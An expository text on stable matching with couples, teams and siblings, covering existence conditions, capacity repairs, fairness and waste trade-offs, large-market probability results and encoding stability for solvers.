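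Even when couples prefer being in the same region to being apart and agree on how to rank the regions, a stable matching may not exist. Biró and Klijn show this with an example from the economist David Cantala. An earlier condition called togetherness does guarantee a stable matching, but they consider it very strong because it makes couples behave much like single applicants.

### Substitutes and bilateral substitutes

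Responsiveness belongs to a wider family of conditions under which a new offer never makes a couple want one that it has already turned down. The same holds whenever job offers are substitutes for the couple. This is not true of Dana and Eli, because a Boston offer for Dana would make Eli want a Boston job that he had turned down.

A responsive couple can also fail the substitutes condition for a harmless reason. Suppose a hospital offers its only post to either Rosa or Sam, and the couple choose Rosa. If another hospital then makes Rosa a better offer, they would like Sam to take the first post after all. The economists John Hatfield and Fuhito Kojima proposed a looser condition, bilateral substitutes, that allows this. It covers only cases where the hospital whose offer was rejected and the hospital making the new offer have no other offers open to the couple. It doesn't cover this example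 because the first hospital had also offered its post to Rosa.

Biró and Klijn report that if every hospital has one post, all weakly responsive couples satisfy bilateral substitutes, and that this condition is enough to guarantee a stable matching. An assistant can use the condition mainly by asking each partner whether an offer to the other would make them reconsider a job they had turned down. Couples who want to be in the same city will usually say yes, which means they fail even this wider condition, so it does not help the people who most need it.

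### When one hospital can hire both partners

If hospitals have several posts, even responsive preferences may not guarantee a stable matching. In *Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Couples having Responsive Preferences*, Khare, Roy and Storcken (2025) give an example of one hospital with two posts. The hospital ranks Faye first, then Gus, Hana and Mo, but it prefers the pair Faye and Mo to the pair Gus and Hana. Faye and Mo are a couple. Mo wants to work there and Faye would rather not, but they prefer both working there to neither having a job.

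If the hospital has Gus and Hana, Faye and Mo can offer to join as a pair, and the hospital accepts. Faye then resigns, because the couple prefers that only Mo work there. The hospital hires Gus for the empty post and replaces Mo with Hana, so it has Gus and Hana again. Klaus and Klijn's theorem doesn't cover this case because their hospitals have one post each. Splitting a larger hospital into single posts wouldn't reproduce its preferences, because a ranking of doctors for one post can't express a preference between two pairs.

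Khare and colleagues found that, when couples have responsive preferences, a stable matching exists for all possible preferences of the doctors exactly when hospitals prefer any two doctors ranked between the partners to the couple itself. This requirement doesn't apply to couples whose lower-ranked member would be among the hospital's top choices anyway. The corresponding condition on couples is called extreme altruism. Unless a hospital is large enough to take nearly everyone, a couple must prefer that one partner get a better post elsewhere than that both work there, even if the other partner ends up without a job. An assistant could test for extreme altruism by asking about pairs of posts, but the psychology couples reported nearly the opposite preference.

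In *Characterizing Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Non-Responsive Couples*, Khare and Roy (2025) study couples who depart from responsiveness only to work at the same hospital. In their first example, two hospitals have two posts each, and both again rank Faye, Gus, Hana and Mo in that order. Faye and Gus prefer the second hospital and Hana and Mo prefer the first, but Faye and Mo most want to work together at the first.

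Suppose they do. Hana outranks Mo and would rather be at the first hospital, so she takes his post and he moves to the second. Faye follows him, displacing Gus. But Gus also outranks Mo, so he takes Mo's new post, and Mo goes back to the first hospital. Faye follows again, displacing Hana, and everyone is back where they started. The cycle happens because Faye, who can get a post almost anywhere, follows a partner who can't keep his.

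Khare and Roy prove a condition for the case where all hospitals rank doctors alike, for example by exam score. A stable matching then exists for every common ranking of the other doctors if and only if the higher-ranked partner, Faye, never gives up a hospital she prefers in order to join the lower-ranked partner, Mo. Mo may still give up a hospital he prefers in order to join Faye. If hospitals rank doctors differently and agree only on which partner in each couple is better, the guarantee also requires a restriction on Mo's preferences. When Faye is at a hospital other than her favourite, he may give up a hospital he prefers in order to join her only if she also prefers that hospital to the one she is at.

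They also ask when an assistant could ignore couples' preferences, provided that couples prefer two jobs to fewer. With a common ranking of doctors, it essentially could when no other doctor ranks between the partners. There are exceptions, such as when one doctor ranks between them and the lower-ranked partner is last. An assistant could check this from the scores alone. But if partners' scores were unrelated, a given couple among 500 doctors would have only a 0.4% chance of ranking next to each other. A more promising test is whether the higher-ranked partner ever follows the other, although couples have no obvious reason to favour the career of the partner with the better score. That test also covers only couples who depart from responsiveness to work at the same hospital, not those who do so just to live in the same city.

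### Teams whose members agree

People in a team care about whom they work with as well as where. In 2012 the economist Marek Pycia proved that a stable matching exists in such cases if the rule for dividing a team's proceeds keeps preferences pairwise aligned. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two people who share two possible teams rank those teams the same way, with the employer counted as a team member. For instance, if members split a project's profit equally, everyone ranks projects by profit per head, so no two of them can disagree. *Computing Stable Matchings under Complementarities and Preference Misalignment* (Iwase, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) starts from this condition.

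An assistant can't apply the theorem just by checking that one set of rankings contains no disagreement. Huang (2022), in *Two-sided matching with firms' complementary preferences*, gives an example with three workers and three firms, each of which will hire only one particular pair:

| Firm | Team it wants | Which member would rather be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First | Uma and Vik | Vik, who prefers the second firm |
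| Second | Vik and Wes | Wes, who prefers the third firm |
| Third | Wes and Uma | Uma, who prefers the first firm |

No two people share more than one team, so they can't disagree about how to rank the teams they share. But whichever firm hires its pair, one of the two will leave to form another team with the person who has no job. Pycia's guarantee covers rules for dividing a team's value that keep people's preferences aligned whatever each team is worth, and no such rule could produce all of these rankings.

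Huang's own condition restricts the teams and allows workers to have any preferences. It applies to firms that never drop one worker because another becomes available. With such firms, a stable matching always exists if every loop with an odd number of teams includes a team that contains at least three of the people in the loop. The three pairs above form a loop that fails this test. A similar loop of four firms has a stable matching, but one of five does not. An assistant could check the condition quickly from a list of the teams that each firm would accept. The condition's weakness is its assumption about firms, since most employers who want a team would still replace one member with a better candidate.

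### An anchor and a common ranking

Pairwise alignment fails when employers and workers want opposite things, as they often do over pay. In October 2026 Iwase and colleagues proposed two conditions that together guarantee a stable matching without restricting how firms rank teams. First, each firm must have an anchor, a worker who belongs to every team it could hire. The second condition, which they call transitive alignment, requires a single ranking of all the possible teams that agrees with every worker's preferences among the teams that worker could join. Huang's example satisfies the first condition, because each firm has only one possible team, but the three workers' preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all of them.

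A common ranking isn't enough without anchors. In their counterexample, here with names added, the firm Atlas will hire only Asha and Cleo together. The firm Birch would most like Asha alone, but would also hire Bo and Cleo together. Everyone prefers a job to none. Asha prefers the Atlas team to working alone at Birch, and Cleo prefers the Birch team to the Atlas one. One ranking fits all of this, with Bo and Cleo at Birch first, Asha and Cleo at Atlas second, and Asha at Birch last. Yet there is no stable matching:

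| Matching | Who blocks it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asha at Birch | Atlas, Asha and Cleo | Asha prefers Atlas, and Cleo has no job |
| Asha and Cleo at Atlas | Birch, Bo and Cleo | Cleo prefers Birch, and Bo has no job |
| Bo and Cleo at Birch | Birch and Asha | Birch prefers Asha, and she has no job |

A matching in which nobody has a job is also unstable. Any two of these teams share a worker or a firm, so only one can exist at a time. The first two moves go up the common ranking, but the third goes from the top to the bottom. Birch can make that move because its two possible teams have no workers in common. If Cleo belonged to both, she would have to agree to the change, and she would refuse to join a team she ranked lower.

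Iwase and colleagues describe the anchor condition as mild because one can add a dummy worker to all of a firm's teams, but this doesn't help the people in the example. A dummy at Birch whose preferences followed the common ranking would veto the change from Bo and Cleo to Asha, so the enlarged market would have a stable matching. The real Birch can still dismiss Bo and Cleo and hire Asha, so an assistant that relied on the dummy would wrongly report a stable matching.

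When both conditions hold, their algorithm finds a stable matching by a version of deferred acceptance in which firms can repeat rejected proposals:

1. Firms take turns, and each proposes to the best team that it hasn't yet tried and prefers to its current one.
2. A worker refuses unless the proposal is better than their present position. If anyone refuses, the proposal fails and the algorithm records who refused.
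3. If everyone accepts, the new team forms. The firm releases anyone it no longer needs, and any other firm that loses a member loses its whole team.
4. A failed proposal becomes available again once everyone who refused it has since become free.

Suppose an archive project needs Pia and Quinn, a bridge project needs Quinn and Rosa, and a canal project needs only Rosa. Quinn prefers the bridge to the archive, and Rosa prefers the canal to the bridge. The bridge project forms its team first. The archive project then proposes to Pia and Quinn, but Quinn refuses. When the canal project hires Rosa, the bridge team breaks up and Quinn is free. Ordinary deferred acceptance would stop there, leaving Pia and Quinn without work although the archive project still needs both. If the archive project repeats its proposal, it fills its team.

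The proof that the process ends assigns a number to each matching. Suppose the common ranking has m levels, numbered from 1 at the bottom to m at the top. Each firm contributes a digit, which is the level of its current team or 0 if it has none. Writing the digits from largest to smallest in base m + 1 gives the number. A firm's own changes can only raise its digit, because the anchor has to prefer the new team. A firm loses its team only when one of the members joins a higher-ranked team, so whenever a digit is lost, a larger one is gained. In the example, the number goes from 32 when the bridge team forms to 48 when Rosa leaves and 52 when the archive team forms. The number can't rise forever, so the algorithm must stop. In the market with Atlas and Birch, it would go from 4 to 8 to 12 and back to 4.

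The algorithm is guaranteed to find a stable matching, but not quickly. The limit on the number of steps grows rapidly with the number of firms and ranking levels, and choosing a firm's best team can be slow if it has very many to consider. In tests on simulated traffic, vehicles play the role of firms and choose routes made of time slots at intersections. The departure slot is the anchor, and the number of pedestrians along a route gives the common ranking. With 5 to 100 vehicles on a grid of 25 intersections, the algorithm found a stable matching in every run. Without repeated proposals, the matchings had blocking groups, and more of them as traffic increased. We can learn little about human teams from these tests, because the researchers assigned the time slots their preferences.

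An assistant could check both conditions if people told it enough. Finding an anchor only requires comparing the teams that a firm would accept. To check for a common ranking, the assistant can draw an arrow from each team to every team that a shared member likes better, treat ties as links in both directions, and look for a loop that includes a strict preference. These checks are fast, but collecting the rankings may not be. If 12 people could form any team of four, each person would have to rank 165 possible teams. People may also have reasons to misstate their rankings, a question the authors leave to future work.

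The anchor condition suits teams built around one person, such as a research group that hires assistants for a particular scientist. It excludes much ordinary hiring. For example, a hospital that would give its only post to either Ana or Ben has no anchor, though deferred acceptance handles that market easily. A common ranking is plausible if members share the proceeds equally or care only about a project's success. It is less likely where people have friends and rivals, because Uma may want to work with Vik while Vik would rather work with Wes. A market can violate both conditions and still have a stable matching, as an example from Iwase and colleagues shows. An assistant that finds a condition violated should still search for a stable matching, without promising to find one.

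## Extra places and weaker standards when no stable matching exists

When a market has no stable matching, a system can still produce an answer that uses the couple's ranking of pairs by adding posts or weakening part of the stability standard. In the market with the couple c1 and c2, the single doctor s and hospitals h1 and h2, one extra post at h2 is enough. Then c1 can work at h1, while c2 and s both work at h2. The single doctor would rather be at h1, but h1 prefers c1, so there is no blocking group and all three doctors have jobs.

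Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, proved that, whatever the doctors' preferences, adding or removing at most two posts at each hospital can always produce a market with a stable matching. The total number of posts never falls, and it rises by at most four, however large the market is.

### Sharing posts, then rounding

The proof starts by letting doctors hold fractions of a post. In the market above, let x be the couple's share of the pair h1 and h2, and let y and z be the single doctor's shares of h1 and h2. Nobody can exceed one full post, which gives three limits that matter (the couple's own limit, x ≤ 1, follows from them):

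- h1 has one post, so x + y ≤ 1.
- h2 has one post, so x + z ≤ 1.
- s can do one full-time job, so y + z ≤ 1.

The four matchings that the couple would accept are the whole-number solutions, and none is stable. A lemma that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1967 guarantees a stable solution in fractions. Stable here means that for every possible assignment, some doctor, couple or hospital involved in it has no capacity left and likes everything it already has at least as much as that assignment.

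Here the solution is x = y = z = ½. Both partners work half-time, and s works half-time at each hospital. The couple can't get more work because h2 is full and has nobody it likes less than c2. Similarly, s can't get more work at h1, which is full and prefers c1, and doesn't want more at h2 because s already has a full-time load and likes h1 better.

Rounding then turns the fractions into whole jobs under two rules. An assignment with a share of zero stays at zero, and anyone whose shares add up to a full load keeps a full load. Each hospital's new number of posts is the number of doctors it receives, so a hospital that was full stays full. Anyone who had reason to refuse an assignment before rounding therefore still has that reason afterwards, and the matching is stable for the new numbers of posts.

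To round, the procedure removes the limits on posts one at a time and fills as many posts as the remaining limits allow. Suppose it removes h1's limit and the limit on the total, but keeps h2 at one post. The couple's share x can then rise to 1, which forces z down to 0 and y up to 1. The couple gets both jobs, and s joins c1 at h1, which now has two doctors. Nguyen and Vohra (2015), who use this market as an example in a draft of the same paper, point out that the procedure could have removed h2's limit instead, which would put the extra post at h2, as in the opening example. The proof works either way, but s gets a first choice in one case and a second choice in the other.

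The procedure removes a hospital's limit only when the fractional assignments left there involve at most three posts. Rounding them all down would give the hospital fewer doctors than posts, and rounding them all up would give it more. These two totals differ by at most three, so each is within two of the number of posts. A counting argument shows that the procedure can always find a limit to remove until every assignment is a whole number.

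Scarf's lemma guarantees that a fractional solution exists but gives no fast way to find it. Csáji and colleagues note that computing one is PPAD-hard. An efficient method would therefore also compute Nash equilibria efficiently, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. Nguyen and Vohra don't regard this as a barrier in practice, because the Wharton School has used a course allocation scheme that relies on a similar computation.

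### How many posts a repair takes

Wu, Xu and Biró (2026), in *Capacity Modification for Matching with Couples*, lowered the bound on the increase in total posts from four to one, for markets where each couple wants either two jobs or none. Each hospital may still gain or lose up to two posts. They also showed that the bound cannot be lowered to zero. In their example, with three hospitals, four couples and two single doctors, no way of moving the nine posts between hospitals within the two-post limit produces a stable matching.

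Typical repairs are even smaller. Wu and colleagues examined 12,830 simulated markets that had no stable matching. Adding one post created a stable matching in 96.4% of them, and adding two or three posts at different hospitals did so in the rest. In the 6,087 of these markets that had as many posts as doctors, moving one post from one hospital to another also worked every time.

However, moving a post can also restore stability by leaving the couple without jobs. If h2's only post moves to h1, the couple's one acceptable pair disappears, so s works at h1 and the matching is stable. Moving h1's post to h2 also leaves the couple without jobs. An assistant told to keep the total number of posts fixed would report a successful repair either way, although it had only made it impossible for the couple to get what they wanted. In this market, a stable matching that employs the couple requires an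 additional post.

Adding posts doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues tested each of 12,000 markets with several numbers of posts, keeping the same 100 doctors and the same preferences. In 2,166 markets, a stable matching existed with 90 posts but not with 95, while the reverse was true in 1,587. An organization that adds posts for other reasons therefore can't assume that a stable matching will still exist.

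The size of a repair also depends on the definition of stability. Wu and colleagues mainly used a definition like the Scottish scheme's, under which a hospital won't replace Ben with Dana and Eli if it ranks Eli below Ben. They also examined 30 markets in which every couple wanted to work at one hospital and all hospitals ranked the doctors alike. All 30 had a stable matching under this definition, but none had one under an alternative that lets Dana displace Ben while Eli takes an empty post. Across all the markets with no stable matching under the alternative, a repair needed about five extra posts on average and sometimes ten.

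### Couples for whom a repair is quick to find

Csáji and colleagues give a fast method that changes each hospital's capacity by at most one post, provided couples' preferences are sub-responsive and sub-complete. Sub-responsive preferences are responsive over the pairs of posts the couple finds acceptable. Sub-complete preferences mean that the couple accepts a pair of hospitals if each partner would accept their own hospital individually. The method translates the market into one where each participant can have several partners, a problem that already had an efficient algorithm.

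The couple c1 and c2 qualifies, even though it refuses any match that gives only one partner a job. Each partner would accept just one hospital, and the couple accepts that pair. Dana and Eli don't qualify, because they aren't responsive. If they refused to live apart at all, they would fail the other condition, because each would accept either city but together they would reject two of the four combinations.

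Finding an exactly stable matching is still NP-hard for couples who qualify, so the extra post makes the problem faster to solve as well as ensuring stability. However, if the two partners in each qualifying couple apply to separate groups of employers, Csáji and colleagues can quickly find a stable matching without changing any capacity, or report that none exists.

Their repair may take posts away from some hospitals. For the same couples, Wu and colleagues found a fast method that only adds posts, at most one per hospital and no more in total than there are couples. Some markets need that many, so a clearinghouse with 50 couples might in the worst case have to find 50 extra posts. It is not yet known whether adding at most one post per hospital is enough when couples can have any preferences.

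All these results assume that hospitals accept the changed capacities. Glitzner (2026), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings*, notes that a matching can be stable with the changed capacities but unstable with the original ones. Suppose the clearinghouse sends both c1 and s to h1, which has money for only one doctor and turns s away. Then s goes to h2, which prefers s to c2 and replaces c2, so the couple leaves. An assistant that proposes an extra post therefore needs the hospital's agreement before it announces the matching.

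### The fewest blocking groups

If the number of posts is fixed, a system can look for a matching with as few blocking groups as possible, since people are presumably less likely to abandon an arrangement when few of them have the opportunity. Csáji and colleagues showed that even approximating the minimum is hard, but a constraint solver can attempt to find it in a particular market. *"Almost-stable" matchings in the Hospitals / Residents problem with Couples* (2016) sets out the problem in a form that solvers can use.

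Minimizing the number of blocking groups may be of little help in choosing a matching. In the market with c1, c2 and s, three of the four acceptable matchings have exactly one blocking group: the couple has both posts and s has none, s works at h2, or s works at h1. These are equally good by this count, although the first employs two doctors and the others employ one. The count also gives the same weight to a couple who could have had two jobs as to a single doctor who could have moved from a second choice to a first.

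Glitzner mentions two other measures, the number of participants who belong to any blocking pair and the largest number of blocking pairs that any one participant belongs to. Applied to blocking groups, the first measure would break the tie against placing s at h1, because the couple's blocking group has four members and the others have two. A couple's grievance therefore counts for more under some reasonable measures than under others, and somebody has to choose a measure before the assistant starts to search.

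### Fairness and waste

In *Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments*, Aziz, Csáji and colleagues (2026) classify blocking groups by how they would affect everyone else. They study daycare allocation, where families rank combinations of places for their children and each centre ranks the children by priority. A matching is non-wasteful if no family can improve its assignment without changing another family's. It is fair if no family can improve its assignment by displacing one or more lower-priority children. A matching acceptable to the families and centres is stable exactly when it is both non-wasteful and fair.

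The definitions also count a place as available to a family if the family itself would give it up. Suppose an older sister has the only place at one centre, and her family would prefer to move her to an empty place elsewhere and give hers to her brother. The centre ranks her above him, so a program that treated her as still enrolled would reject him. The definition of non-wastefulness allows the swap, since it affects nobody else.

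In the market with c1, c2 and s, where hospitals play the part of daycare centres, every acceptable matching meets exactly one of the two requirements:

| Matching | Non-wasteful? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| c1 at h1, c2 at h2, s without a job | Yes | No, s could displace c2 |
| s at h2, couple without jobs | No, h1 is empty and s would prefer it | Yes |
| s at h1, couple without jobs | Yes | No, c1 could displace s while c2 takes the empty post |
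| Nobody has a job | No, both posts are empty | Yes |

Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone. To avoid waste, a system can put the families in order and let each in turn take its best remaining combination. This respects joint preferences because each family chooses for all its children at once. If the couple goes first, it gets both posts, and if s goes first, s gets h1.

A system can keep a matching fair by starting with an empty one and allowing an improvement only if it gives nobody a justified complaint. In the example, employing the couple would give s a justified complaint, and placing s at h1 would give the couple one, so the process stops with s at h2. Aziz and colleagues show that this approach always produces a fair matching in which nobody can use a free place without creating unfairness. But in the example only one of the three doctors gets a job, and h1 stays empty although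 s and c1 both want to work there.

Aziz and colleagues show that keeping non-wastefulness while ignoring less serious complaints doesn't guarantee that an acceptable matching exists. Suppose the system recognises a complaint only if the family would have to displace someone from every place it wants. Placing s at h1 would then be acceptable, because the couple's complaint relies partly on the empty post at h2. But the problem returns if we add a fourth doctor, t, who wants only h2 and ranks below c2 there. When s works at h1, t fills the empty post, and the couple can displace both s and t. When the couple has the posts, s can displace c2 as before.

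Another approach ranks all the families on one list and recognises such a complaint only if everyone it would displace is lower down. If no child already has a place, letting families choose in list order satisfies both requirements in a single pass. If some children do have places, this may not work, because a displaced child may be unable to go back. Suppose Iris has the only place at Elm but prefers Cedar, which has two. She and another child, Kai, get the places at Cedar, and Jonas, who is first on the list, takes hers at Elm. Twins who rank below Jonas but above Iris and Kai then claim both places at Cedar. Their complaint is valid under the list, but Iris could not return to Elm because Jonas has her place. Aziz and colleagues prove that in this market every matching that leaves Iris no worse off is either wasteful or open to such a complaint.

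They count a family's complaint only if everyone it displaces can return to their initial assignment, which they call resettlement. The twins' complaint no longer counts, because Jonas has Iris's old place. A matching that meets this standard and wastes nothing always exists. To find one, the system repeatedly picks the highest family on the list that can improve its assignment, makes that change, and returns any families it displaces to their initial assignments. Each step helps one family and harms only families below it, so the process can't return to an earlier matching and must end.

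It may take a very long time, though. Finding such a matching is PLS-hard, a label for problems where each improvement is easy to find but the number of improvements needed may be enormous. The costs of the different standards compare as follows:

| Complaints that the system recognises, alongside non-wastefulness | Is a matching guaranteed? | How hard is it to find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Any that would displace someone of lower priority | No | NP-hard |
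| Only those where every new place comes from displacing someone | No | NP-hard |
| The same, but only against families lower on a common list | Only if no child already has a place | One pass without existing places, otherwise NP-hard |
| Any against families lower on the list who can return to their initial assignments | Yes | PLS-hard |

In all four cases, a program can quickly check whether a matching meets the standard, as long as families have listed their acceptable combinations. An assistant can therefore show its principals that a matching meets the standard it promised, even if finding that matching took a long search.

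### Who bears the cost

Each concession burdens a different party. Splitting up the couple hurts the couple, often without anyone noticing. The hospital or its funder pays for an extra post, which costs about $100,000 per additional resident according to an American Medical Association estimate cited in Nguyen and Vohra's draft. But Wu and colleagues found that, in markets that already had a stable matching, allowing one more post let nearly two more doctors find jobs on average, because the reshuffling also filled empty posts elsewhere.

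If posts move between hospitals, losing two is minor for a programme with 30 residents but halves a programme with four. Small programmes are often rural. The draft shows that the procedure can leave a hospital's numbers unchanged if no couple applies there. It can also favour hospitals with flexible limits when choosing where to make changes. A clearinghouse could tell an assistant which limits are flexible, which would be better than letting the choice depend on the order in which the software happens to process the hospitals.

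Weaker standards keep the number of posts fixed, so the burden falls on applicants. Some miss out on better places that their priority entitled them to if the matching is non-wasteful but unfair, or are denied places that stay empty if it is fair but wasteful. Resettlement protects families who already have a place, but newcomers low on the list can lose places the system had provisionally given them.

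Where nobody can add places, the burden falls on applicants. Aziz and colleagues kept capacities fixed partly because daycare centres are short of qualified teachers and physical space. A centre whose staff can look after 12 children can't take a thirteenth to settle a dispute between two families. Calendars are stricter still, because no amount of money lets a manager who is free only at three o'clock attend two meetings then.

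In such cases an assistant has to choose between waste and unfairness. An unused hour cannot be recovered, which favours filling it even if someone with a stronger claim has to wait until next week. Daycare places last for months or years, and priorities may reflect a family's need, so passing over a family with high priority does more harm. Letting people choose in a known order is the simplest rule that wastes nothing and still respects joint preferences. But the order determines who loses, so the people concerned should agree on it before the assistant can work out whom the order will favour.

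## How often stability fails in large and simulated markets

An assistant needs extra posts or a weaker standard only when no stable matching exists. The proofs of non-existence show that this can happen, but not how often. The example with c1, c2 and s requires a particular combination of rankings, which is rarer in markets with more hospitals. Suppose a couple will accept only one pair of hospitals, one single doctor is also applying, and all the other rankings are random. There is no stable matching only if the single doctor's top two hospitals are the couple's two, the first choice prefers the partner applying there, and the second choice prefers the single doctor. This happens one time in four with two hospitals in the market, one time in 40 with five, and about one time in two million with 1,000.

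A bigger market also has more doctors, so there are more chances for a coincidence. With n hospitals, n single doctors and m couples, there are m × n combinations of a couple and a single doctor, and each has a chance of about 1 in 2n² of forming a trap. The expected number of traps is about m/(2n). As the market grows, this number falls towards zero if couples are a shrinking share of the market, but stays the same if they are a fixed share. The count covers only the smallest kind of trap and ignores everyone else who might want the same posts, but theorems about large random markets have the same dividing line between shrinking and fixed shares.

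### Few couples and short lists

Kojima and colleagues study a series of ever larger markets, where n is the number of hospitals. Doctors draw their lists at random, under four conditions:

- The number of couples grows more slowly than the square root of n (at most in proportion to n^a, for some a below ½).
- The length of each doctor's list grows no faster than a small multiple of log n.
- No hospital is more than a fixed number of times as likely as another to appear on a given doctor's list.
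- The number of single doctors is at most a fixed multiple of n.

Hospitals can rank doctors in any order, but they must prefer every applicant to an empty post. Each partner in a couple draws an individual list, and the couple can combine the two lists into a ranking of pairs by any rule. A couple might, for example, delete pairs of hospitals that are too far apart, so the theorem covers couples like Dana and Eli, whose preferences aren't responsive. Under these conditions, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as n grows.

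The proof uses a simple procedure:

1. Run deferred acceptance on the single doctors alone.
2. Add the couples one at a time. Each applies to pairs of hospitals in order of preference, and any single doctors it displaces wait.
3. Let the displaced single doctors apply down their lists, one at a time.

The procedure fails if anyone applies to a hospital where a member of another couple has already applied. It fails in the market with c1, c2 and s because the single doctor, s, first gets h1, the couple then takes h1 and h2, and s applies to h2, where c2 has already applied. If the procedure finishes without failing, the matching is stable, because no couple has lost a post and left a hospital with an unexpected vacancy.

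In a large market, two couples rarely want the same hospital, and a displaced doctor will probably find an empty post before reaching a hospital that holds a couple. Short lists help keep posts empty. If n doctors each list k of n equally popular hospitals, the probability that a given hospital is on nobody's list is about e^−k. With 10,000 hospitals and lists of four, about 183 hospitals are unlisted. If k grew faster than the natural logarithm of n, the number of unlisted hospitals would shrink to zero, which is why the theorem limits the length of lists.

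The theorem describes a limit as markets grow, and Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for a market with a few thousand participants. So they simulated markets of different sizes in which single doctors listed ten hospitals and couples listed about 40 pairs. With 20 couples, they found a stable matching in every market of more than 1,000 posts. When the number of couples equalled the square root of the number of posts, they found one in at least 96% of markets with 2,000 posts or more. With 600 couples and 26,000 posts, roughly the size of the American market for new doctors, they found one in about 95% of markets. The true rates may be higher, because their program could miss a stable matching that existed.

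They also point out that a weaker goal, having few blocking groups relative to the size of the market, would be trivial to meet. A clearinghouse could match the single doctors and leave every couple without jobs, and only the couples, who are few, would have reason to block. An evaluator who scored an assistant by the proportion of satisfied participants could therefore give high marks to one that ignored couples.

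The same argument applies to employers that need teams. A stable matching is still likely if team size and the number of workers each employer considers stay within fixed limits, and the share of employers with complementarities shrinks fast enough as the market grows.

### When couples are almost a fixed share

The square-root condition is too strict to explain the success of the American clearinghouse. Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim (2010), in *Matching with Couples Revisited*, note that about 16,000 single doctors from American medical schools and 800 couples took part that year. The square root of 16,000 is about 126, far fewer than 800. They proved that a stable matching is still likely when the number of couples grows like n^(1−ε), where n is now the number of single doctors and ε can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, a market with 10,000 single doctors could have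 about 4,000 couples, and one with a million about 250,000.

The argument starts with the chain of displacements that a new couple sets off. Suppose there are 125 posts for every 100 doctors and all hospitals are equally popular. Each displaced doctor then has at least a one-in-five chance of landing in an empty post. The chain reaches five hospitals on average, and only about 1% of chains go beyond 20. These figures don't depend on the size of the market, so in a larger market a chain is less likely to reach a hospital that holds an earlier couple.

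The risk still grows with each added couple, because the tenth must avoid the hospitals of nine others and the hundredth must avoid those of 99. For m couples, the total risk is roughly proportional to m² log n / n, which goes to zero only if m grows more slowly than the square root of n. The risk depends on the number of pairs of couples, just as the number of pairs of people explains why a group of 23 will probably include two with the same birthday.

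To get past this limit, Ashlagi and colleagues change the order in which couples apply. Their procedure, sorted deferred acceptance, adds couples one at a time and lets displaced single doctors find new posts before the next couple applies. If a new couple displaces an earlier one, the procedure restarts with the new couple just ahead of the one it displaced. Suppose Kim and Lee would displace Max and Nina because a hospital prefers Kim to Max. If Kim and Lee apply first, Max's post is already taken when he and Nina apply, so they go elsewhere and no couple has to give up a post.

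Reordering fails if couples can displace one another in a circle. To show that circles are rare, the proof lists the hospitals that each couple's arrival could plausibly affect. These lists are short compared with the market, and any two seldom overlap. Couples whose lists overlap, directly or through other couples, form clusters of at most 3/ε couples, and a circle within a cluster is unlikely. An order that works therefore almost always exists, and the procedure finds it in time nearly proportional to the size of the market. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness proofs, because the procedure is allowed to fail on rare markets.

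The doctors in this model can rank every hospital, but there must be more posts than doctors. Without spare posts, one couple can prevent stability in a market of any size. Suppose 999 single doctors and one couple apply to 1,000 hospitals with one post each. The single doctors would take any post, and the couple would take any two posts but not just one. Every hospital ranks one partner first, the single doctors next and the other partner last. If the couple gets two posts, at least one single doctor has none, and the hospital with the lower-ranked partner would rather hire that doctor. If the couple gets none, at least one post is empty. The lower-ranked partner can take it while the other partner displaces a single doctor at another hospital.

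Ashlagi and colleagues also proved the opposite result for markets where couples make up a fixed share. With n couples, n single doctors and a sufficiently large multiple of n hospitals with one post each, the probability that no stable matching exists stays above some positive constant, however large n becomes. A given couple and a given single doctor have preferences that can prevent a stable matching with a probability proportional to 1/n². There are n² such combinations, so the expected number of these conflicts stays roughly constant as n grows. With so many spare posts, there is also a fair chance that nobody else applies to the two hospitals involved, which leaves the conflict unresolved. The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant, which could be small.

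Data from a single market can't establish which theorem applies, because the theorems assume different growth in the number of couples. For example, 800 couples is 5% of 16,000 single doctors, but it is also about 16,000 to the power 0.69. If the number of single doctors doubled, a fixed percentage would give 1,600 couples, while a fixed exponent would give about 1,290. In simulations with 600 markets per setting, sorted deferred acceptance succeeded about equally often at every market size when the percentage of couples was fixed, and more often in larger markets when the percentage fell as markets grew. Measured failure rates are therefore more useful than either limit for a clearinghouse of a given size.

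### Siblings and common priorities

Siblings applying for daycare are linked in the same way as couples. According to *Daycare Matching with Siblings* (2026), Sun and co-authors showed in 2025 that a stable matching is highly likely in large markets where daycare centres have similar priorities over children. An extreme case shows why similar priorities could help. Letting families choose in ranking order produces a stable matching if every centre uses the same ranking, siblings are next to each other in it, and no child already has a place.

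A common ranking helps less when other applicants rank between members of the same family. In the market with c1, c2 and s, both hospitals' preferences fit the ranking c1, s, c2, but no stable matching exists. Wu and colleagues measured how often such failures occur in another 12,000 simulated markets, each with 500 doctors and 500 posts at 50 hospitals that all ranked the doctors alike. Every market without couples had a stable matching. None existed in 2.5% of markets with 12 couples and 35.3% of markets with 250 couples, where every doctor had a partner.

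These markets came from an archive that didn't include the couples' joint preferences, so Wu and colleagues supplied them, and real couples might choose differently. The doctors also had individual scores, so partners could be far apart in the ranking. Siblings probably have closer priorities, since daycare centres mostly consider things that are the same for both children, such as the parents' working hours.

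### Stability as a list of conditions

Wu and colleagues could count the markets without a stable matching because they used a constraint solver, which can prove that none exists. To use one, an assistant has to turn stability into conditions on variables. In the market with c1, c2 and s, let x be true if the couple has both posts, y if s works at h1, and z if s works at h2. Six conditions are enough:

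| Reason for the condition | In logic | As an inequality |
|---|---|---|
| h1 has one post | Not both x and y | x + y ≤ 1 |
| h2 has one post | Not both x and z | x + z ≤ 1 |
| s takes at most one job | Not both y and z | y + z ≤ 1 |
| s is at h1, or h1 has c1, whom it prefers | x or y | x + y ≥ 1 |
| s is at h2 or somewhere better | y or z | y + z ≥ 1 |
| The couple has both posts, or h2 has s, whom it prefers to c2 | x or z | x + z ≥ 1 |

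A satisfiability solver takes the logical version of the problem and either finds true and false values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. Here exactly one of x and y must be true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. If x is true, y and z must both be false, and if x is false, both must be true. Either case breaks the second condition. The solver thus proves that no stable matching exists, without listing the matchings.

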